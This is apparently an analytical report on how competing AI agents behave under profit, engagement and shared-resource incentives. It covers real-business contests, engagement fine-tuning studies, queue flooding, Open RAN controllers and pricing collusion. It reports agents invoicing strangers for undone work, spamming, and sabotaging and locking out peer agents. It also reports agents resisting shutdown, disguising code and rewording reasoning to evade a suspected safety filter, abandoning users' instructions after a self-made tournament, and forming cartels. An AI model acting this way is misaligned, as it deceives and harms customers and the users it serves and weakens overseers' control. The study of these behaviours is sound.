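Contests with real customers avoid some of this uncertainty. In *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), Bottleneck Labs gave each of seven models $300 and an unlocked computer, and told it to make as much money as possible. Over 72 hours the agents earned nothing. Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that its providers blocked them, so it invoiced strangers for more than $12,000 for work it hadn't done. Bottleneck Labs cancelled the invoices immediately. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 email addresses of job seekers from an online forum and sent them spam.

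The agents in the vending simulations excused their misconduct on the grounds that nobody real gets hurt. That excuse didn't apply in this experiment, whatever the models believed, so the results give some reason to expect misconduct outside simulations too. But each model had only one run, and because the agents ran separate businesses, the experiment provides no evidence about collusion.

Andon Labs began a larger contest, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, on 30 November. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses and competed to make the most profit. Each business had $1,000, a bank account, a website and 77 hours (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). The rules required easy refunds and delivery within a day, and banned unsolicited messages to potential customers.

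| Model | Sales by its five businesses | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

All 15 businesses lost money, and Astra came first despite selling nothing. It spent only $65 per business on advertising. Astra had calculated that doing nothing would be the most profitable plan, a conclusion Andon Labs attributed more to pessimism than to data, according to 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026). On these results, a business that spent nothing would have beaten all 15. Most new businesses lose money in their first three days, so ranking agents by profit over such a short period favours agents that do little. An operator who wants a lasting business would need to measure profit over a much longer period.

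The contest can show how agents treat real customers when only profit counts, but it shows little about how they treat each other. The businesses sold different things, including funeral programmes and Santa-themed products, so they had few customers to compete for and no common price to fix. They resembled the messaging agents with separate customers, where even a relative score did no damage. The ban on unsolicited messages also ruled out the spam that Bottleneck Labs had seen. To learn whether the arena's cartels would form in a real market, Andon Labs would have to let several agents sell the same product to the same people, give them some way to contact each other, and be ready to stop them if they agreed on a price.

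## What happens when agents are rewarded for engagement?

The vending agents lied to suppliers to save money. An agent rewarded for clicks, likes or viewing time has a reason to mislead its audience.

Suppose two agents write posts about the same news story for 100 readers, and each reader likes one of the two. If both posts are accurate, each gets 50 likes. If one agent exaggerates, it might get 60 and leave 40 for the other. If both exaggerate, each gets 50 again, but all 100 readers have now seen something misleading. When two shops undercut each other, their customers at least pay less, whereas agents competing for a shared audience can gain readers in ways that leave the audience worse off. They can also gain readers by writing better posts, so the outcome depends largely on which is easier and on how readers react.

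In the message model, agents used up a customer's attention by sending too many messages. In this example, each agent sends one message, and the harm comes from the messages' content.

### Training a model to win likes

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether training a model to win over an audience makes it less honest. They had two small, publicly available models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news articles. The prompt for the posts asked for something "aimed at getting the most likes, while staying faithful to the facts".

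In training, the model wrote two posts about each of 1,024 articles, reasoning before each post. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 readers with different biographies, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each reader commented on both posts and liked one. El and Zou trained the model to produce the post that most readers preferred, along with the reasoning that led to it. In a second method, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the readers' comments.

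They then tested the models on 1,024 new articles. The simulated readers chose between posts from the trained and original models, and GPT-4o checked the posts for harmful content. The table shows the results for social media.

| Model | Training | Win rate against original model | Posts with disinformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None | – | 1.66% |
| Qwen | Preferred posts | 55.4% | 3.97% |
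| Qwen | Preferred posts and comments | 57.5% | 4.79% |
| Llama | None | – | 7.78% |
| Llama | Preferred posts | 52.8% | 6.64% |
| Llama | Preferred posts and comments | 52.4% | 5.53% |

Qwen's disinformation rate rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, or from about 17 posts to 49, which is the 188.6% increase in the paper's abstract. Llama's disinformation fell from about 80 posts to 57, even though Llama also became better at winning likes. The four relative changes average to a 71% increase, which is high mainly because Qwen started near zero. The average rate rose from 4.7% to 5.2%, an increase of about 11%.

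The evidence from sales is weaker. Text feedback raised Llama's rate of misrepresentation from 2.28% to 2.60%, which is about three more pitches in 1,024. The paper reports this as a 14.0% increase. But when GPT-4o checked the original model's pitches three times, the measured rate ranged from 1.76% to 2.54%, so the change is smaller than the variation between checks.

The election results are more consistent. Disinformation rose by 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points for both models under both methods, from a starting rate of 5–6%, and populist language became more common in every case. El and Zou also tried to train GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, which rejected the election task as unsafe but accepted the sales and social media tasks.

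The abstract pairs some gains with harms from different models or training methods. The 6.3% increase in sales comes from Llama trained only on preferred pitches, while the 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing comes from Llama trained with text feedback. For elections, the 4.9% gain in votes comes from Llama, but the 22.3% rise in disinformation and the 12.5% rise in populism come from Qwen. Only the social media figures all come from one model and one method. The abstract that El and Zou published for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, keeps the same pairs.

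The pattern remains when the figures are matched properly. Llama with text feedback gained 5.9 points in sales alongside the 14.0% rise in misrepresentation, and 4.9 points in elections alongside 26.2% more disinformation and 8.5% more populism. All the gains are win rates, so a "6.3% increase in sales" means that simulated customers chose the trained model's pitch 56.3% of the time, not that it sold 6.3% more.

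### What can simulated readers and an AI judge show?

GPT-4o counted a post as disinformation only if it contained numbers that weren't in the article. In one example, an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, and the trained model's post gave the number as 80. A correct figure from another source would also have counted as disinformation, but an invented quotation without numbers would not. Human labels matched GPT-4o's on 18 of 20 social media posts, which is evidence that GPT-4o applied the test fairly reliably, but not that the test measures disinformation well.

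The results also depend on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with readers described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The trained models again won more likes, but disinformation in social media posts rose in only one of the four cases, Qwen with text feedback, from 2.70% to 4.79%. Populism and misrepresentation rose on average with both audiences.

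The untrained models show roughly how much these rates vary by chance. Their prompts didn't mention an audience, so their rates should have been about the same in both experiments. But Qwen's was 1.66% in one and 2.70% in the other, and Llama's was 7.78% and 5.86%. Llama's apparent improvement could therefore be mostly chance. Qwen's increase with text feedback is the most reliable of the social media results, because it is somewhat larger than this variation and appeared with both audiences.

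Some of the gain in appeal carries over to people. In a test with 38 participants and 49 products, people preferred the pitch from Llama trained with text feedback in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, close to the 55.9% in simulation. The result is less certain than it looks, because the statistical test treated all 925 choices as independent although each person made many of them. The participants also spent no money and had no particular reason to check the claims. El and Zou note that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalise fabrication. Nobody tested whether people would like the social media posts that contained invented numbers.

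El and Zou's experiment tested what happens when one model learns to please an audience. Both posts in each training pair came from the same model, and no rival adapted in response, so the experiment did not test the "race to the bottom" that El and Zou say their results warn of. It also lacked a comparison model trained on randomly chosen posts, which would have shown how much of the change came from fine-tuning itself.

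Other work suggests caution about simulated audiences. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) found that moving news up the feed had the largest effect on simulated users, because they engaged mostly with posts at the top. People favour the top of a feed too, but they scroll, whereas a language model receives the whole feed as one input. The simulation matched an earlier study in the direction of the effects but not their raw size. *Do LLM-Driven Agents Exhibit Engagement Mechanisms?* (2026) warns that simulated engagement may partly reflect the preferences of one particular model. GPT-4o-mini simulated all 20 of El and Zou's readers, so their opinions may have been much less varied than their biographies.

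No direct replication of *Moloch's Bargain* seems to have appeared by December 2026. The closest test is *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), which studied situations such as a customer asking for a refund. In one model, training towards business goals raised the deception rate from 21% to between 23% and 25%, while training towards honesty lowered it to 17% or 18%. The paper treats this as directional evidence only. The effect is in the same direction as in El and Zou's results, and similarly small.

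### How creators adapt to a ranking

On most platforms, an algorithm decides which posts people see, so creators have to make posts that the algorithm will promote and the audience will like. *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms* (Hron, Krauth et al., 2022) gives the example of a change to Facebook's main feed. In 2018, the head of BuzzFeed warned that the change was boosting junk and divisive content, and it also led to more negative political messaging in Poland.

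*Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models this process. The model is easiest to follow with two creators and one reader. Each creator makes a post with quality $q$ and clickbait $c$, and the platform shows the reader whichever post has more engagement, $q+c$. The reader gets a benefit of $1+q-c$ from a post and ignores any post whose benefit would be negative. Being shown is worth 1 to a creator. Quality costs $q$ to produce, and clickbait is free.

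Each creator adds clickbait until the reader is barely willing to stay, at $c=1+q$. Readers tolerate more clickbait in a better post, so the creators still have a reason to invest in quality. In equilibrium, each picks a quality at random between 0 and 1. A post of quality $q$ then wins with probability $q$ and costs $q$, so no choice does better than any other. The winning post has an average quality of 2/3, but the clickbait cancels out all of the reader's benefit.

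| How the platform chooses | Average quality | Average clickbait | Reader's average benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest engagement | 2/3 | 5/3 | 0 |
| Highest quality | 2/3 | 0 | 5/3 |
| At random | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Readers would be better off with random posts than with the most engaging ones, even though creators would put no effort into quality if posts were chosen at random. Ranking by quality is best for readers, but platforms can rarely observe quality directly.

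Making clickbait harder to produce can lower the quality of winning posts. If a unit of clickbait takes half as much effort as a unit of quality, the average quality of the winning post falls from 2/3 to about 0.14, because creators put so much of their effort into clickbait. Immorlica and colleagues suggest that platforms might therefore improve quality by publishing their ranking rules, since creators would no longer waste effort working them out.

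These results assume that all readers are alike. When readers differ in how much clickbait they tolerate, ranking by engagement can sometimes serve them better than random choice, but it can also produce less engagement than ranking by quality would. The results also assume that readers know what a post is worth before they open it. This is more doubtful, since clickbait works partly by hiding what a post is worth.

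The model predicts that better posts will also contain more clickbait. Immorlica and colleagues tested this on Twitter data, using anger to measure clickbait and the number of "favourites" to measure quality. The two tended to rise together, but the correlation was only 0.13 in the engagement feed. Favourites are also a form of engagement, so the correlation may mostly show that angry tweets get more engagement.

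Competition between creators also differs from price competition because creators choose what kind of content to make and how good to make it, rather than a single number. *Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems* (Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt, 2022) models when creators specialise. Suppose one reader wants kettle reviews and another wants recipes. In the model, a post that serves both readers equally well is $\sqrt{2}$ times as "large" as one that serves only one of them that well, and the cost of a post is its size raised to the power $\beta$. Serving both readers therefore costs $2^{\beta/2}$ times as much and reaches twice as many people. This is worthwhile only if $\beta$ is 2 or less, which matches the threshold in the full analysis. Above 2, creators specialise, so they face less competition for each kind of reader and can make a profit.

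Hron and colleagues found that adding randomness to a ranking algorithm's recommendations encourages creators to make broadly appealing content, while reducing it leads them to specialise. Platforms may not notice such effects in their usual experiments, because they can't easily assign creators to separate versions of a site, and creators take time to adapt.

A platform can also reward creators with attention. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (Chen, Li and Preuss, 2026) shows that a platform funded by advertising may do best by recommending some posts that viewers would be better off not seeing. The exposure encourages the creators of those posts to produce more, which attracts further attention to the platform.

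All of this is theory, and it assumes creators who know the rules and respond perfectly. AI agents might fit that assumption better than people do, since they can easily try many versions of a post and keep whichever gets the most clicks.

### Do people want what they engage with?

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared what Twitter's algorithm selected with what users said they wanted. In February 2023, for each of 806 users, they collected the engagement algorithm's top ten tweets and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in a random order.

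The tweets the algorithm chose expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger (a standard deviation measures how much ratings usually vary). Among political tweets, the gap was 0.75. The chosen tweets were also 0.24 standard deviations more hostile towards the reader's political opponents, and readers felt worse about those opponents afterwards.

Users liked the tweets chosen by Twitter's engagement algorithm slightly better overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but liked its political tweets less, by 0.18. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site when the algorithm chose their feed. So, at least for political content, the algorithm increased time spent without showing people more of what they said they wanted.

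Milli and colleagues built a third feed from the ten tweets each user most wanted to see, out of roughly 20. It was less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it removed tweets from the other political side. It contained less hostility towards the reader's own side, but about as much towards the other side. Asking people what they want may therefore reduce the anger in their feeds but still leave them hearing mainly from people they agree with. This result is tentative because the feed drew on only about 20 tweets per person.

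The audit compared two selections of existing tweets, so it couldn't measure how the algorithm had changed what people wrote. If people had already learned to write angrier tweets, the chronological feed would contain them too, and the comparison would understate the algorithm's influence. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey. Readers who felt worse about their political opponents after reading a tweet may not have felt that way for long. Experiments on Facebook and Instagram that ran for up to three months found no significant effect of the ranking algorithm on hostility between political groups.

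### More advertising, less listening

Profit and engagement can conflict inside a single firm. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that measured this conflict among almost 35 million listeners to Pandora, an American music streaming service. Pandora randomly assigned listeners to groups with three, four or six advertising breaks an hour and an average of 1, 1.5 or 2 advertisements per break, so the schedules ranged from 3 to 12 advertisements an hour. The actual differences were smaller because breaks had to wait for the end of a song and some slots had no suitable advertisement, but the highest group still heard more than twice as many advertisements as the lowest. Listeners stayed in the same group for 21 months, from June 2014 to April 2016.

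People who heard more advertisements listened for fewer hours and on fewer days, and were more likely to have stopped listening by the final month. The long-run effect was three times as large as a one-month experiment would have measured. Goli and colleagues think that listeners may need time to notice a change in advertising, and that listening habits change slowly.

A made-up example shows how this could put two agents in conflict. Suppose the profit agent adds 10% more advertisements per hour, and listening falls by 1% in the first month and by 3% in the long run. The number of advertisements played then rises by 8.9% at first and by 6.7% eventually. A short test would overstate the gain, but even after a long test the profit agent would favour the change, which reduces the listening that the engagement agent is rewarded for.

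Advertising also led more people to pay for the ad-free version, which gave Pandora another reason to interrupt its free listeners. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* describes a later experiment that varied advertising for more than seven million users over 18 months. Subscriptions settled at their new level in under six months, but listening took more than a year to do so. A firm that judged its agents after six months would therefore see the full gain in subscriptions but only part of the loss in listening.

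In the later experiment, the researchers also considered giving each listener a different amount of advertising. They estimated that this could raise subscription profits by 7% without reducing advertising profits, but would leave listeners 2% worse off on average. The company would gain from better coordination between two parts of its business, but partly by making its customers worse off.

### When agents are also the audience

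Simulated readers are a poor substitute for people in some ways, but AI agents may increasingly be the real audience. El and Zou point out that if people let assistants do their shopping, the simulated buyers used to train a sales agent would closely resemble the buyers it will face. Sellers would then have a reason to learn what persuades a language model, whether or not it would persuade the customer.

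Models already seem to vary in how well they attract each other's attention. *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026) studied simulated social networks whose members ran on different models. The choice of model explained 10.2% of the variation in engagement when two models took part, and 31.7% in a more varied mixture. The paper warns that if people delegate their posting to assistants, a platform could end up rewarding the most engaging model instead of the most relevant or best posts. An agent could then win attention because of the model it runs on, without exaggerating or trying to compete.

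Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, offers evidence from outside a simulation. *When Agents Talk* (2026) classified 18.28% of 228,684 posts there as harmful, including toxic, manipulative and malicious ones. Groups of posts about philosophy and identity drew much more engagement on average than the larger technical communities. This difference shows what agents respond to, but not whether they changed their posts to get a response. It is also unclear how much of the activity was autonomous, because people can automate posts through agent accounts. Two coordinated spam campaigns produced thousands of posts, peaking at about 5,000 in one minute.

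## What happens when agents optimise speed, cost or task completion on shared systems?

Agents rewarded for profit or engagement compete for customers. Agents scored on speed, cost or finished tasks may never deal with a customer, but they still share computers, budgets, files and settings. One agent may take capacity another is waiting for, undo a change another has just made to a setting, or need a program to be in a state that makes another agent's task impossible.

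### Flooding a queue

Suppose the shop has three warehouses, each with its own efficiency agent, scored on how soon its parcels leave. All three use the same courier, which offers one van at a time. An agent gains 18 points if it gets the van and loses 1 point for each request it sends, and its chance of getting the van equals its share of the requests.

If each of the three agents sends one request per van, each gets a third of the vans and gains 5 points on average. If one agent sends 4 while the others still send one, it gets two-thirds of the vans and gains 8. But once all three send 4, each gets a third of the vans again and gains only 2. This is an equilibrium, and the requests use up 12 of the 18 points that each van is worth. With ten agents, they would use up about 16. If requests used up no points, there would be no equilibrium, because an agent could always gain by sending more.

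In August 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment close to the free case, in which agents managed job queues for a system with limited bandwidth. When the agents had no other way to coordinate, they wrote background programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs, about one for every 20,500 requests. A background program uses no tokens once it is running, so charging these agents for tokens would hardly have discouraged them.

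The figures don't show how much work the flood of requests prevented. If the system could have handled only about 117 jobs anyway, the agents wasted requests but lost no jobs. If rejecting requests used up bandwidth, they may have lost many. A run in which the agents took turns would show which happened.

Anthropic blames both scarcity and conformity. The agents all made frequent requests, a tactic that only helps an agent whose rivals make fewer. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on rules, but expects the result to depend on the agents' instructions and on how readily the model collaborates.

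### One program, three languages

Agents in a queue can take turns, but taking turns doesn't help if they need the same object in different states. In another experiment, Anthropic put three copies of one model on separate virtual machines and told each to migrate the same Python program, which ran on a fourth machine. One agent had to move it to Rust, another to Go and the third to TypeScript, and at first none of them knew about the others. They could have written three versions side by side, but only one could replace the original. Each episode lasted four hours, and Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model.

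With every model, the agents quickly assumed that someone was obstructing them on purpose. They began to sabotage each other while protecting their own work, and the sabotage became more aggressive over time. They shut down each other's programs, locked each other's accounts and disguised their own code, sometimes as another agent's.

The agents were wrong about the motive, since the others were only following instructions. But an agent whose work is overwritten sees much the same thing whether the cause is malice or a conflicting instruction. Once it retaliates, the others have real evidence that it is hostile, so its mistaken belief helps create actual hostility between them.

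Some agents hesitated. One, running Mythos Preview, considered cutting off the others' access. It called this "potentially harmful to real colleagues", but weighed that harm against an endless fight that would leave the program unusable.

Anthropic classified the episodes by how the fight ended. In a settlement by force, one agent locked the others out. In a settlement by passivity, all but one agent gave up. In a truce, every agent agreed to a resolution, such as standing down. The remaining episodes never settled.

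Most runs with the two oldest models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or never settled, and dozens were still unresolved after four hours. Runs with Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 mostly settled within two hours. Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, reached a truce in 98% of its runs (about 118 of 120).

That figure describes only how the runs ended. In some runs with Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview, one agent won by force, then reversed what it had done and made peace. Anthropic counted these runs as truces, but an operator whose service went down during the first hour might disagree.

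Many of the truces were still impressive. Agents apologised in the notes attached to their code, removed their malicious programs, explained the conflict and asked for a human to step in. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had "behaved with integrity" and that it had itself behaved badly. Anthropic suspects that it matters whether agents can foresee how others will react and recognise when to stop and defer to a person. The agents that made peace had realised that the others had conflicting instructions rather than hostile intentions.

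### Does a truce serve the operators?

At most one of the three users could get the language they had asked for, so no truce could satisfy them all. But if the agents stop, clean up and ask for a human, the users rather than the agents can still choose the language.

In several episodes with Mythos 5, the agents themselves proposed and ran a tournament to decide which language performed best. The Rust agent expected to win, described the proposal in its reasoning as "self-serving but genuinely principled", and reminded itself not to be caught choosing measures that favoured Rust. The Go and TypeScript agents lost, handed over the program and abandoned their users' instructions.

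The losers' concession is evidence that Mythos 5 doesn't simply maximise task completion. An agent that did would have joined the tournament and gone back to fighting if it lost. But the losers honoured the truce by giving up what their users had asked for. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a commentary on the experiment, concludes that the truce succeeded but the delegation failed for two of the three users.

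A performance test may also favour the wrong migration. Suppose the migration to Go is worth 20 points to a user whose whole team writes Go, while the migration to Rust is worth 10 to the user who asked for it. Rust wins the tournament if it runs faster, but the users would probably have chosen Go if they had talked, or they might have kept Python.

A tournament that finishes one migration is better than four hours of sabotage, and if all three users worked for the same firm, the firm might care more about speed than about the choice of language. The agents could have kept these benefits by recommending the winner and waiting for approval.

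Mythos 5 had also been quick to reach agreements in a very different setting. It underlies Fable 5, which started every cartel in Andon Labs' June arena. According to Anthropic's system card for the model, the prompt there set the goal of earning more than the other agents and warned that only the most profitable would keep operating. The cartels and the tournaments were both agreements among agents, and both harmed someone outside the agreement. A high truce rate therefore isn't enough to reassure an operator, who also needs to know what the agents agreed to.

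### Conflicts that nobody planned

The migration experiment can't show how often such fights occur. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* describes it as a stress test in which the researchers deliberately gave the agents contradictory tasks and full control of the machines, a combination it considers rare in normal use. The experiment also used only Claude models.

But something similar has happened by accident. Anthropic's system card describes a case the company found while monitoring its own use of Mythos 5. Several agents were solving maths problems, and a faulty set-up sometimes started them in the same workspace, with shared files and a shared limit on requests. Although their tasks didn't conflict, many of them shut down the agents they shared resources with and tried to avoid being shut down themselves, in some cases by disguising their programs.

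Some of these agents also wrongly assumed that a safety filter was scanning their reasoning and stopping them for using particular words, so they changed their vocabulary.

Anthropic observed only one such case, and describes this behaviour as rarer than others that appeared in fewer than one in 10,000 monitored responses. But most of an organisation's agents may not share a workspace with other agents. The rate among those that accidentally do, which is the rate an operator would need, could be much higher.

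Agents can overwrite each other's work even when they share a goal. The agents building a compiler for Anthropic couldn't divide the job of compiling the Linux kernel, so they all hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes.

In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) studied more ordinary requests in four simulated environments where several users had to share something, such as a computing budget, a codebase or the money for a group food order. They tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba. In all four environments, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. Depending on the model and the environment, agents overrode other users' requests, made unsupported claims about other people, or stalled as the team grew.

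A single agent takes the whole group's losses into account, like the single sender in the message model, and it also doesn't need to exchange messages. The gap therefore reflects both conflicting incentives and the difficulty of coordinating, but the fixes that worked suggest which mattered in each case. For the food orders, Paliskara and colleagues blocked agents from ordering until they had read their messages, and this rescued more failed orders than running them again. At least some of those agents had therefore failed because they missed information, not because they put their own users first. When agents shared a budget, a designated leader and clearly stated priorities helped, as we would expect if users want different things and someone has to give way.

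### Control programs in mobile networks

A similar problem occurs in mobile networks, without language models. A network's base stations have many adjustable settings, such as transmission power and antenna angle. Open RAN (open radio access network) is a design that lets an operator run control programs from different suppliers on the same network. Programs called xApps read the network's measurements and change its settings every ten milliseconds to one second. Some use trained models and others follow fixed rules. One xApp may try to save energy while another tries to raise throughput, the amount of data the network delivers per second.

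In *PACIFISTA*, Brach del Prever, D'Oro and colleagues (2024) ran two programs on an experimental network, one to save energy and one to increase throughput. Both controlled how many of a base station's 50 blocks of radio capacity went to one group of users. Alone, the throughput program delivered about 4 megabits per second, and the energy-saving program kept the allocation to about 5 blocks. When they ran together, the allocation swung back and forth. Throughput was about half what the throughput program achieved alone, and the network used more capacity than it did under the energy-saving program alone, so both programs missed their goals.

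Neither program planned anything or reacted to the other. Every quarter of a second, each drew a new allocation at random around its own fixed average. They resembled the two editing agents with targets of 100 and 200 words, except that they made large changes instead of small ones. The experiment shows that overwriting a shared setting can keep both programs from meeting their goals, but it doesn't show how well programs would cope if they were trained. In a separate comparison of three trained programs with the same goals, Brach del Prever and colleagues measured mostly low levels of conflict.

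When few people are using the network, the throughput program also needs little capacity, so the two goals no longer conflict. Brach del Prever and colleagues therefore reject the option of never running the two programs together, although it would avoid the problem. They also reject a single controller for the whole network, because it would have to search through too many combinations of settings in real time.

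Their alternative is to test programs before deployment and measure how differently they affect the network, on a scale from 0 to 1. The operator can use these measurements to decide how much interference is acceptable, and then sets the largest difference it will allow. Of the ten possible pairs among five test programs, three could run together at a limit of 0.25 and eight at a limit of 0.5.

### Direct, indirect and implicit conflicts

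The O-RAN Alliance, the industry group that writes the Open RAN specifications, classifies conflicts by how the programs affect each other. The examples in the table follow *AI-Powered Conflict Management in Open RAN* (Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz, 2026).

| Type | How the programs conflict | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | They change the same setting | Two programs ask for different transmission power at one base station |
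| Indirect | One changes a setting with a known effect on the other's metric | A coverage program tilts an antenna, and the program responsible for moving phones between stations sees more dropped calls |
| Implicit | One affects the other's metric through a link that nobody has recorded | One program moves phones to quieter stations nearby, while another lowers those stations' power to save energy |

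An operator can find direct conflicts by listing which program controls which setting. To find indirect conflicts, it also needs a record of how each setting affects each metric. Implicit conflicts appear only in the results, for example as poor signal on phones that one program has just moved. The operator then has to work out the cause.

The same distinctions apply to other agents. The code migration was a direct conflict because all three agents were changing the same program. The shop's handling fee and slow delivery are separate settings, but both drive customers away, so the conflict is indirect if the shop knows about these effects and implicit if it doesn't.

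The number of possible conflicts grows quickly. Wadud and colleagues estimate that 20 programs sharing five settings create about 10,000 combinations to check at every interval. The models they trained to classify conflicts were 3.2 times as fast as fixed rules and almost perfectly accurate. But they trained and tested the models largely on artificial conflicts, because real networks rarely produce every type. An unforeseen conflict might be harder for the models to recognise.

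### When should the network step in?

Some conflicts disappear without intervention, so detecting one doesn't settle what to do about it. *Confidence-Aware xApp Conflict Triage in Open RAN* (Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz, 2026) tested a rule that sometimes calls for waiting. The study simulated 13 base stations and 117 devices, with a coverage program that requested more power and an energy-saving program that requested less. The network had to keep its weakest signal at or above −95 dBm (values closer to zero mean a stronger signal).

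The rule predicts how strong the signal will be once both requests take effect. In earlier simulations, 95% of its predictions were within 3.36 decibels of the true value, so the rule allows for an error of that size. If the prediction is −91.64 dBm or higher, the signal should stay above the target even with such an error, and both requests go ahead. If the prediction is below −98.36 dBm, the rule blocks or reduces the power cut. Between those values, it delays the cut for up to two half-second cycles while it waits for another measurement.

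The table gives averages over 20 simulations.

| Rule | Throughput (megabits per second) | Energy (joules) | Signal below target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow every request | 68.4 | 4,513 | 92.8% |
| Coverage program always wins | 76.8 | 4,426 | 78.5% |
| Wait when uncertain | 80.2 | 4,396 | 58.2% |

Energy use fell even when the energy-saving program was always overruled, perhaps because a station must transmit for longer to reach a phone with a weak signal. As in the shop's prisoner's dilemma, the conflict hurt both sides, so it could be resolved without either side losing. The best rule saved only 2.6% of the energy, though, and still left the signal below target more than half the time.

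The waiting rule's advantage is harder to explain. It sometimes allows power cuts, yet it protected the signal better than a rule that always favours coverage, which should have done at least as well. Wadud and colleagues credit the way their method handles each intervention, but they didn't test which part of the method produced the improvement.

They also report 30% fewer interventions under the waiting rule. In the run they describe, the coverage-first rule intervened in all 400 conflicts, while the waiting rule intervened in 280, postponed 101 and allowed 19. But postponing a power cut still changes what the energy-saving program does, and if postponements count as interventions, the reduction is less than 5%.

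*Cost-Aware Conflict Triage for xApp Control Conflicts in Open RAN* (Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz, 2026) describes a related simulation that accounted for the drawbacks of intervening, such as extra signalling and delay. Four programs produced about 118 conflicts per run. The method postponed 66.8% of them, intervened in 19.8% and tolerated the rest. Its net benefit was 0.132 per intervention, 3.9 times as much as when the network intervened every time.

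Comparing methods by their benefit per intervention favours one that intervenes only in the clearest cases. Averaged over every conflict, including those left alone, that selective method gained 0.027, while constant intervention gained 0.034. A simpler rule, to intervene whenever the expected benefit exceeded the cost, gained 0.047. An operator who relied on benefit per intervention would therefore choose the method that gained least overall. These values come from a formula whose weights an operator can choose, not from measured losses in a network.

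## Why do competing agents sometimes collude?

Agents that flood a queue or overwrite each other's settings would all do better if they held back. But when the agents are sellers, the same restraint raises prices for customers.

### The message model as a market

The message model can also describe a market, with the same numbers. Suppose three rival shops each have an agent that decides how many kettles to sell a day. Kettles cost the shops nothing, and if the agents sell $Q$ kettles in total, the price is $12-Q$. An agent that sells $n_i$ kettles therefore earns $n_i(12-Q)$. Each agent sells 3 kettles when they act separately, but would sell only 2 in a cartel.

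To include the customers, economists add up the difference between the most each buyer would have paid and the price they did pay. This customers' surplus is $Q^2/2$ here, because each additional kettle is worth a little less to its buyer than the one before.

| | Competition | Cartel |
|---|---|---|
| Kettles sold | 9 | 6 |
| Price | 3 | 6 |
| Sellers' profit | 27 | 36 |
| Customers' surplus | 40.5 | 18 |
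| Total surplus | 67.5 | 54 |

The cartel earns the sellers an extra 9 and costs the customers 22.5. The remaining 13.5 goes to nobody, because it is the value of the three kettles that customers no longer buy, which were worth between 3 and 6 each to them and cost nothing to supply. Cutting the total from 9 to 6 was an improvement when one shop ran all three agents and counted only the value of its messages, but here the same cut is price-fixing.

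### How patient must the sellers be?

In the cartel, each agent earns 12 points a round. One agent can earn 16 by selling 4 units while the others still sell 2 each. If the others respond by competing from then on, each agent earns 9 a round. Cheating would then gain the agent 4 points once and lose it 3 in every later round.

Let $\delta$ be the weight an agent gives to the next round compared with the present one. A point two rounds away counts for $\delta^2$, and so on. The cartel is stable if the later losses are at least as large as the immediate gain:

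$$3\delta+3\delta^2+3\delta^3+\dots=\frac{3\delta}{1-\delta}\ge 4, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \delta\ge\frac{4}{7}.$$

An agent that changes its prices daily should pass this test easily, because money tomorrow is worth almost as much as money today. But $\delta$ also falls with the chance that there won't be another round. Slow detection makes a cartel harder to sustain too. If the others take two rounds to notice cheating, $\delta^2$ has to reach 4/7, so $\delta$ has to be at least about 0.76. The fruit pickers, too, held back together only where they could see each other work.

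More sellers make cheating more tempting. With $n$ sellers, the condition becomes

$$\delta\ge\frac{(n+1)^2}{(n+1)^2+4n},$$

which is 0.53 for two sellers and 0.72 for eight.

This shows only that a cartel can last once it exists. Selling 3 kettles each in every round is also an equilibrium, no matter how patient the agents are, and the theory doesn't predict which of the two they will reach.

### Programs that learned to collude

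In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) tested whether pricing programs would learn to collude. The programs used Q-learning, an older method of learning by trial and error. A Q-learning program keeps a table of the estimated long-run profit from each price in each situation. It usually charges the price with the highest estimate, sometimes tries one at random, and then updates the table. In the main experiment, two programs sold similar products, chose from 15 prices and remembered only the previous round. They were not instructed to cooperate and could not communicate.

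The researchers measured the outcome by how much of a perfect cartel's extra profit the programs captured:

$$\Delta=\frac{\pi-\pi^N}{\pi^M-\pi^N},$$

where $\pi$ is the average profit per seller, $\pi^N$ is the profit under competition and $\pi^M$ is the profit under a perfect cartel. Depending on how the programs learned, $\Delta$ ranged from 70% to 90%. In the kettle market, 80% would mean that each seller earned 11.4, compared with 9 under competition and 12 in the cartel.

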